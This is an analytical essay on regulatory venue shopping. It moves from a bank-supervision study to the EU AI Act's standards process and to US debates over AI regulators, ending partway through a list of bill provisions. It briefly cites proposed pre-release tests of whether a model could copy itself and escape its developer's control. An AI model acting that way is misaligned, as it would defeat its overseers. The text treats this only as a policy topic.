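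Banks can normally influence who supervises them by choosing between a state and a national charter. If banks under state supervision get better ratings, their supervisors may be lenient, but safer banks may also prefer state charters. Some companies have clearly shopped for a regulator. In the April 2013 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues cite Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender that moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. One of its previous regulators had been examining its property appraisals more closely, and another had criticised a type of mortgage.

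The Riegle Act of 1994 led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, in turns of 12 months, or 18 months for smaller banks. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year. Because the turns follow the calendar, there is no reason to expect a bank to be systematically weaker when the federal examiners arrive. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare the same bank under state and federal examiners, while allowing for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter.

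Both sets of examiners use the same rating scale, known as CAMELS, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. It covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The rating affects what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether regulators approve its mergers. The main analysis used 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010, all of which had received a 1 or a 2 at their previous examination.

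Federal supervisors gave ratings that were 0.095 points worse on average, which is equivalent to marking a bank one grade lower in about every tenth or eleventh examination. A bank's rating seldom changes, so even this gap was nearly a third of the standard deviation of a bank's own ratings over time. After allowing for banks' size, profits and capital, the gap was still 0.081. The gap was largest for management (0.119), where examiners probably have the most discretion, and smallest for liquidity (0.057).

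The changes in ratings show the same pattern. Federal supervisors made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades and state supervisors made the other 38%. Agarwal and colleagues describe federal supervisors as downgrading banks almost twice as often, though the ratio is closer to 1.6. State supervisors made 55% of the 2,951 upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and then partly recovered after a state one.

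Banks also behaved differently under federal supervisors. They reported more bad loans, held slightly more capital and earned lower returns, but their lending growth did not detectably change. Some of their figures began to change in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. If banks were preparing for the stricter examiners, the true difference between the supervisors may be larger than the ratings suggest.

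The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), which represents state regulators, objected strongly to an early version of the study. It argued that state and federal examiners coordinate their work, so nobody can attribute a joint rating to one agency. Examiners do coordinate on many examinations, but that should make state and federal ratings more alike, and the study still found a gap. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the results hold when they exclude the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which the agencies examined jointly.

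CSBS's other main objection, that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the right one, is stronger. State examiners may understand local conditions better, and a downgrade can be a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues reply that banks whose federal ratings had been unusually harsh compared with their state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A gap one standard deviation wider went with a 40% higher chance of serious trouble. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. They accept that the comparison between states doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures, and that the best rate of bank trouble may be above zero. But to show that venues matter, it is enough that one set of supervisors was consistently harsher than the other.

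State and federal supervisors seem to have disagreed largely because state supervisors cared more about the local economy. A rise of one standard deviation in local unemployment was associated with a gap about 50% wider between their ratings. State supervisors were also more lenient where the state spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners. In January 2012, Agarwal and colleagues had partly attributed the gap to industry capture, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) called unsubstantiated and insulting. By 2013 the researchers had found no support for corruption as the cause. Supervisors were less lenient in states where more examiners went on to jobs in finance, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners were favoring future employers.

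Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank in every period. Once they began to alternate, bank ratings improved by 0.081 points relative to similar banks that stayed under federal supervision throughout. Halving the strict supervisor's turns apparently made supervision more lenient, although the written rules were the same.

### What carries over to AI

The bank study makes it plausible that Commerce officials and the NSA could reach different verdicts on the same AI model even if they used identical tests. Bank ratings differed most where examiners had the most discretion, and deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough probably involves a lot of discretion. The results from the start of the rotation also suggest a risk in splitting the work between agencies, since a strict examiner may have less influence when a more lenient one shares in the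 decisions.

The direction of the result doesn't carry over to AI. State bank supervisors were lenient partly because they worried about local banks and jobs, and a state with few AI developers has less reason to protect them. No equivalent finding shows whether the NSA would be stricter than Commerce. The size of the gap can't be applied to AI either, because no AI agency has a rating scale with a comparable history.

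Bank supervisors also have legal powers to examine a bank and order it to fix problems. CAISI tests models by agreement, so a developer that disliked its examiners might stop cooperating. The companies tested by each agency would then have partly chosen it, which would be a problem for any comparison between agencies. The rotation removed this problem from the bank study.

There are also far fewer AI models than banks. Suppose two agencies tested different models, and their ratings varied as much as a bank's ratings do over time. Each agency would need to complete about 170 evaluations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in banking. CAISI had completed far fewer by May 2026. If both agencies tested the same models, they would need fewer evaluations, but they would have to keep their results from each other until both had finished.

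### What limits venue shopping

The most basic limit on venue choice is legal jurisdiction. Countrywide could change supervisors because the law let it change charters, whereas a bank in the rotation could not request state examiners twice in a row. If a body has no authority over an issue, anyone who wants it to take up that issue must first persuade Congress or the president to grant the authority.

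A group's budget also limits which venues it can use. In the invented example, a group with only $100,000 can't afford to approach the regulator and has to settle for the institute. A richer group can try both, which raises its expected gain from $180,000 to $206,000 if voluntary guidance adds nothing once there is a binding rule and success in one venue doesn't affect the chances in the other. Additional venues can therefore be worth more to well-funded groups.

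Opponents can follow a group to its new venue. If the companies in the example hire lobbyists and cut the group's chance at the regulator from 30% to 15%, its expected gain there falls to $30,000, and the institute becomes the better choice. Boehmke and colleagues found that the amount of lobbying on an issue in one branch was strongly related to the amount in the other. Opponents may be following each other, or both sides may lobby everywhere when an issue is important. It is harder for opponents to follow a group into secretive venues, like the ones used by the officials in Guiraudon's study.

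Even a well-chosen venue can change after it takes over an issue. Kaunert and Léonard examined what happened to European asylum policy after the officials had moved it. Later treaties gave more power to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Court of Justice, all of which were friendlier to refugees than interior ministers were. EU laws set minimum standards for asylum that required several governments to improve their own rules. France and Germany, for example, had to add grounds for protection. In 2008 the court struck down some of the most controversial provisions of the EU law on asylum procedures.

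The move also made it harder to go back. In 2003 David Blunkett, then British home secretary, called for the United Kingdom to withdraw from the Geneva Convention on refugees, and the opposition leader Michael Howard did the same in 2005. But the country had signed up to EU asylum laws based on the convention, and Kaunert and Léonard argue that it could no longer withdraw from the convention without leaving the EU.

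Their findings cover only the legal treatment of people who have applied for asylum, not EU border policy, which affects whether people can reach Europe to apply. The interior ministries may therefore still have got much of the restriction they wanted.

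## From 2021: European AI rules and the technical standards bodies

The EU's AI rules, like the European migration case, involve a venue that is hard for opponents to enter, but here lawmakers wrote the venue into the law. The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, sets out what high-risk AI systems must achieve. It leaves most of the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

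### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 9 of the Act requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. A provider can interpret this requirement itself, but it then has to convince the authorities that its interpretation is correct. It is safer to follow a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, because a product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching EU requirements.

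The EU has regulated products this way since 1985. The European Commission described the process in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard. It sent its first AI request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the Act had become law.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write a draft.
3. The national standards bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft, and then normally a formal vote.
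4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Companies that follow the cited standard get the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to withdraw the citation.

The presumption doesn't excuse a company from the law, but it requires an authority to show what the company did wrong. This matters more because most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner.

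EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, including a provider's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its AI. The working group agreed on a draft in October 2025, and the public enquiry closed in January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the standard was adopted on July 12 and cited on October 14.

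Authority is therefore divided between JTC 21, which writes the standard, and the Commission, which can refuse to cite it. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. It could also write its own rules, called common specifications, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

### Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping

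Companies have long been able to choose between standards bodies. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, analysed how the owner of a technology, or another sponsor of an idea, chooses a body to certify it. In their model, the sponsor picks a certifier, which studies the product and decides whether to approve it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the sponsor and how much they care about users.

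The sponsor would like a friendly certifier, but users know which certifiers are friendly and discount their approval. In a simplified version of the model, a certifier approves the product if:

benefit to users + α × sponsor's profit ≥ 0

Here α is the weight that the certifier gives to the sponsor's profit, so a certifier with an α of zero cares only about users. Users can't observe the benefit themselves. They adopt an approved product if:

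average benefit to users, given this certifier's approval ≥ 0

The sponsor's best choice is the certifier with the highest α that still meets the second condition.

In an invented example, a product would earn its sponsor €100 per user and is equally likely to be worth any amount from −€60 to €40 to each user. Without certification, nobody would adopt it, because its average value is −€10.

| Certifier's α | Lowest value it approves | Chance of approval | Average value if approved | Do users adopt it? |
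|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | 40% | €20 | Yes |
| 0.2 | −€20 | 60% | €10 | Yes |
| 0.4 | −€40 | 80% | €0 | Yes, just |
| 0.5 | −€50 | 90% | −€5 | No |

The sponsor should choose the certifier with an α of 0.4. A friendlier certifier, with a higher α, would approve the product more often, but users would not trust its approval. A sponsor with a weaker product needs a tougher certifier. If the product were worth between −€80 and €20, for example, users would trust only certifiers with an α of 0.2 or less.

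Lerner and Tirole also found that a sponsor with a limited choice of certifiers must make more concessions to users than it would like. If only the strictest certifier in the table were available, a €10 discount would raise the chance of approval from 40% to 50%, and the sponsor's expected profit from €40 to €45 per user.

AI standards differ from the model because the Commission chose the certifiers. It picked CEN and CENELEC and left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, the Commission reportedly did so because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI. If that was the reason, the Commission was venue shopping too.

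The audience for the standard also differs from the one in the model. Users in the model can refuse a product that would harm them, but someone rejected by a biased hiring system had no say in adopting it. The companies that use the standard mainly want legal protection. The Commission therefore has to find the standard persuasive, and the public's protection depends on how well the Commission checks it.

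The model fits best where companies could take an issue to a different standards body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards, which CEN and CENELEC often adopt. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who worked on AI standards at both levels told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also the editor for the matching work in JTC 21.

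The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The standard covers risks to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profits. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and keep what it could. In the model's terms, the companies had backed a certifier whose approval didn't persuade the audience they needed to persuade. They may not have been looking for leniency, though, since a company that sells in fifty countries has good reason to want a single standard.

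### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who said they were involved in the committee, or whom others had clearly described as involved, and adding a few from other online sources.

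| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, but most of those companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

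The count is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that more than 200 experts had registered. If the total was 200, the corporate and consultancy share could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants looking for clients might well mention it more often than civil servants.

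The Commission has given differing accounts of the experts' backgrounds. In January 2025 it acknowledged that most still came from industry. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, based on a March 2025 questionnaire. The accounts may differ partly because they use different categories. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, the same method would make 62% of even Corporate Europe Observatory's list non-corporate. The questionnaire results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders can't check them.

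CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes JTC 21 as having the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. Representatives of small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups have a legal right to take part, and the EU helps fund them. Some of these groups have real influence. The small-business group leads the working group for the quality and risk management standards, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer group ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

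But only national delegations can vote, after agreeing a position with their members at home. A multinational can pay to join the national body in every country where it has an office, while a small German company will usually join only the German one. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders have to present the position agreed at home, but they can choose what to emphasise and when to ask a question.

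Civil society had few representatives on the national committees that publish their membership. It made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one, which still takes part despite Brexit. Membership lists may overstate how many people are active. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. One nonprofit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

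### Technical expertise and political judgement

The Commission defends industry involvement on the grounds that somebody has to turn general legal duties into instructions engineers can follow, and many of the people who know how to do that work for AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it doesn't justify keeping the public from knowing who the participants work for.

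Expertise also helps engineers measure how often a hiring system rejects women and men with similar qualifications, but it is less helpful for deciding how large a difference the law should tolerate, which is a political question. Standards often leave that question open and describe a process instead, such as the steps a company must take to look for bias. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the chair of JTC 21, acknowledged that this can make an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, pointed out that a company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates.

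Shrishak thinks industry had already won the most important battle by persuading lawmakers to see a social issue as a technical one. Insiders protect a policy monopoly in much the same way in Baumgartner and Jones's theory. Still, the EU had used technical standards to support its product laws for almost four decades before the AI Act, so lawmakers may have chosen them largely out of habit. Fundamental rights were the new element, as earlier harmonised standards had dealt mostly with matters such as the flammability of toys.

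Karen Yeung and a co-author named Shaw propose that the European Commission, rather than the standards bodies, should set common specifications for digital products where there is significant political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. A public institution would then have to answer for the value judgements, though companies would presumably lobby the Commission instead.

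Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The complaint relied partly on court rulings that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has a right to see them. The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the rulings don't cover drafts or minutes. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 25, 2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards. It also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The campaigners had found a sympathetic venue, but it had no power to order the change they wanted.

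### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU didn't wait for standards. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a voluntary code of practice covering copyright, information about models and the most serious risks. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led the drafting.

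Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants did not attend. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports a claim by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that these workshops gave companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI privileged access. The drafters needed to learn from developers what was feasible, but with no other participants present, nobody could challenge a company that exaggerated the difficulty of a safeguard.

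The list of risks that developers had to address shrank during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third, in March 2025, the mandatory risks were cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination had become a risk for companies to consider. The final version, published in July 2025, kept the same four mandatory risks. The change suited developers, but the timing alone can't show that their lobbying caused it, because the drafters also had to decide which risks came specifically from the most capable models.

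OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The US government also opposed the code, calling it anti-innovation.

Companies gave up less by refusing to sign the code than they would by ignoring a harmonised standard. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but unlike a harmonised standard, it gives them no presumption of conformity. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The European Union has since removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a binding legal act. According to Digital Policy Alert, someone who complained to the Ombudsman about the code had asked the Commission to use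 that power to give the code "general validity" across the EU.

The code was ready eight months after its first draft, while the first harmonised standard took more than three years from the Commission's original request. This comparison unfairly favours the code, because a voluntary document can leave out details that a standard with legal force must specify.

### Late standards and postponed rules

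The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, well before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Experts spent more than a year of that time on the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to finish the work by the end of 2026. A small group of already active experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a standard went well, the national bodies could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a flaw that a critic had correctly identified. Some of the committee's experts raised concerns about the measures, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence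 standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which Europe's trade union confederation helps to produce.

In an open letter in July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on AI Act rules. In October, LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025) noted that the late standards were adding to calls to pause the high-risk rules. On November 19, the Commission formally proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify EU digital law.

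The European Parliament and the national governments approved a law delaying parts of the AI Act in June 2026. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the first of the delayed rules was due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement now apply from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

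Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 down to keep the work at the international level. The evidence for this is thin, because the interviewees inferred the motive and the delay could have had other causes. The committee was attempting something new, and the Commission itself found the drafts inadequate. Slowing the work would also have been risky, because if lawmakers had kept the original date, companies would have faced the same duties without a standard to protect them. Whatever caused the delay, companies that wanted relief from the high-risk rules got some without having to win an argument about what the standards should require.

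By December 5, 2026, a provider could use EN 18286 to prepare for the high-risk rules, but the duty it supports didn't apply yet. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks for high-risk AI, with others to follow on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) and logging (*prEN 18229-1*) went to public enquiry in May 2026, with publication of the last two forecast for January and May 2027.

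Other parts of the Act do apply, including duties that developers of general-purpose models have had since August 2025. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that a ban took effect on December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A grace period also ended that day for older generative AI systems, whose providers must now mark their output as artificial.

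The new high-risk deadline leaves little room for further delay. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and takes as long to be cited, providers will have about three months to put it into practice before the rules apply.

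## 2023 and 2024: a new AI regulator, existing agencies or a standards institute

The European Union left the details of its AI rules to standards bodies that already had a role in its product law. The United States had no AI law for standards to support, so the debate in Washington began with whether the country needed an AI regulator. A Senate subcommittee put that question to two companies and an academic on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

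### What the companies asked for

At a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licence of any developer that broke safety standards. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, including one of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

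The licence would mostly have applied to products that didn't exist yet. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how any licensing scheme could cover something as broad as AI, Altman said it was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what current models could do. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he preferred to stay at OpenAI but offered to recommend people who could do it.

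IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. An algorithm used in elections, for instance, would come with disclosures about its data and performance. When asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate AI, Montgomery said, "I don't think so", though she accepted that some AI tools might need a licence. Existing regulators had already said they could act in their own fields, and she didn't want to delay addressing present risks.

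Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. That weakens IBM's argument about speed, because relying on existing agencies may not be much quicker than setting up a new one if Congress has to pass new laws and budgets first.

Microsoft took a position between the two on May 25. It thought existing law would suit most applications but made an exception for powerful foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reports that the company wanted a new agency for these models, and licences for the models and the data centres that train and run them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said developers should have to tell the agency about their tests and meet safety requirements before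 release. Microsoft was a close partner of OpenAI, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent opinions.

GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* pointed out that licensing could protect established companies from competition. Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees who specialised in governing new technologies, and few start-ups could match that.

Google disagreed with both Microsoft and OpenAI. In a June 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, it supported a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement in which NIST would advise the regulators of banking, health care and other industries, and it opposed a "Department of AI". It said that regulators with experience of an industry would understand how AI worked there, while a new agency would write general rules that didn't fit such different settings.

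Anthropic had published a memo that April urging Congress to spend more on NIST. The memo argued that governments can't oversee AI systems well until somebody can measure what the systems do, and that NIST had long experience with measurement. It didn't say who should regulate AI once the measurements existed.

These positions broadly suited the companies' businesses. OpenAI and Microsoft had the most advanced model on the market and could expect to qualify for a licence. Google used AI in dozens of products and might not have wanted a single regulator for all of them. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain the positions, because Anthropic was also building frontier models and might have gained as much from licensing as OpenAI.

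### How the hearings framed the choice

Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The law firm Pillsbury lists three Democrats (Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker) and one Republican (Lindsey Graham) as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

The senators and witnesses argued largely by comparison. Graham noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and thought AI should work the same way. The third witness, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had also founded AI companies, preferred the Food and Drug Administration as a model. Montgomery called AI "just a tool", which suggests regulating how people use it. As Baumgartner and Jones would expect, each image made a different institution seem natural. But the image alone didn't determine which institution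 people preferred, since Altman also called GPT-4 a tool and still wanted a licensing agency.

The May hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Their accounts of what AI was and would become supported some forms of regulation and made others seem impractical or even anti-American. Because the study is a close reading of testimony, it can show which arguments senators heard most often but not whether those arguments changed anyone's mind.

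In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for a bill that included licensing by an independent oversight body. Microsoft welcomed it. The company's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* said the framework embraced many of the principles Microsoft recommended. Those principles also included "safety brakes" for highly capable models that control critical infrastructure. Congress never passed the framework into law.

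### What safety advocates and security-minded authors asked for

Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level organisation. He told the senators that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could respond to parts of the problem, but that AI posed so many risks, and changed so quickly, that it needed full-time attention. Under his proposal, developers would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it widely. An agency would then monitor the product and could order its recall.

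*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, set out what a regulator of the most capable models would need: safety standards, a way for officials to see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. To ensure compliance, it discussed giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers and possibly requiring licences. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper, so the companies and the advocates of a frontier AI regulator partly overlapped.

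The State Department commissioned a more drastic plan from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, which published it in March 2024. Gladstone treated advanced AI as a possible weapon and as something its developers might lose control of. It proposed interim safeguards first, then a new agency that could license the training and release of models above certain computing-power thresholds. The department did not adopt Gladstone's recommendations as policy.

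A new agency would need an act of Congress, which could take years. Bullock and colleagues wrote their July 2024 survey of existing laws with that delay in mind. They deliberately included unlikely candidates, such as a power in the Communications Act of 1934 to seize or shut down electronic devices in an emergency. The survey was useful to people who wanted quick action, but it did not argue for any particular agency. Bullock and colleagues also thought that Congress should normally approve a licensing programme for a transformative technology.

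| Actor | Preferred venue | Stated reason | What the venue could do at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New licensing agency | Future models could be very dangerous | Nothing; it did not exist |
| Microsoft | New agency for powerful models; existing regulators for most uses | Many applications share the same underlying models | New agency: nothing. Regulators: enforce existing law |
| IBM | Existing regulators | Risk depends on use; a new agency could delay action | Enforce existing law, with too few resources and powers |
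| Google | Existing regulators, advised by NIST | Regulators know their own industries | Regulators: enforce existing law. NIST: advise |
| Anthropic | NIST, for measurement | Oversight depends on good measurement | Research and voluntary standards |
| Gary Marcus | Cabinet-level body | Many risks; need for full-time experts | Nothing; it did not exist |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Supervisory authority, possibly with licensing | Voluntary safeguards may not be enough | No authority had general licensing power |
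| Gladstone AI | New agency, after interim safeguards | Weapons and loss of control | Nothing; it did not exist |

The people who wanted the strongest powers mostly wanted venues that didn't exist. Those who preferred NIST or existing regulators could get at least part of what they wanted without waiting for Congress.

### Why the safety institute went to NIST

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Two days later, as Britain opened an international summit on AI safety, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST.

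NIST was the easiest choice for an administration that wanted to move quickly. In January 2023 it had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks at Congress's direction, and companies already knew its staff. The president couldn't create a licensing agency by order, but the Commerce secretary could set up a new institute within NIST. Google and Anthropic had both asked for a larger role for NIST a few months earlier. Their support probably helped, but the timing doesn't show that they were responsible, because the administration had enough reasons of its own.

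Biden's order did give Commerce one compulsory power over AI developers. It used the Defense Production Act to require them to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Bullock and colleagues trace the requirement to section 705 of the act, which BIS had mostly used to survey industries that matter to defence. BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

The department said companies had begun reporting by late January 2024, but by July it had published no rules explaining what they had to report. Republican officials and some technology lobby groups questioned whether the law allowed the requirement, arguing in part that an act about production couldn't justify restrictions. Bullock and colleagues thought the published objections were weak, though nobody had tested them in court.

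The department could therefore demand the results of a company's own tests, but the institute needed the company's permission to run new ones. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn it worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes published their findings on each model after its release. These tests gave the American institute some technical credibility within about a year of its creation. It might not have gained that credibility so quickly if companies had seen it as an enforcer.

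The US AI Safety Institute had a small budget and no law establishing it. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2024, while Britain had started its own programme with £100 million. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make the institute permanent by the end of the year. Congress didn't, which left the next administration free to rename the institute and change its work, as it did in 2025.

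Despite the companies' letter, OpenAI may still have wanted a licensing agency as well as the institute. Companies had an obvious reason to like the institute, because it could find a dangerous flaw before a model's release but had no authority to stop the release if the company disagreed.

### Dividing the work with the security agencies

NIST was poorly suited to test some of the most serious risks. A tester needs classified information, for example, to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate. Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued on October 24, 2024, therefore divided the work. The institute would be the main point of contact for companies that agreed to testing. The NSA would develop classified tests of models' abilities in cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

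A month later the institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests and assess risks together. The institute, a civilian office with a small budget, chaired the group and so coordinated agencies many times its size. By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies.

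This arrangement seems to have been based on expertise. The security agencies contributed their classified knowledge, and Commerce kept the relationship with the companies. But the arrangement depended on the agencies continuing to accept Commerce's lead, because neither the memorandum nor the taskforce gave the institute legal authority over them.

### The Romney group chooses Commerce

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) published a framework for preventing extreme risks from AI. They wanted the government to oversee advanced models that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. They had not decided who should do it and listed four options: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a new body to coordinate existing agencies.

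They had chosen by December 19, when they introduced S. 5616 with a fifth senator, the Democrat Maggie Hassan. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It covered general-purpose models and models designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The smallest data centre covered by the bill could do that many calculations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed.

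The proposed process had four main steps:

1. The office designs a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The test asks how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.
2. A developer that wants to release a covered model runs the test and sends in the results.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
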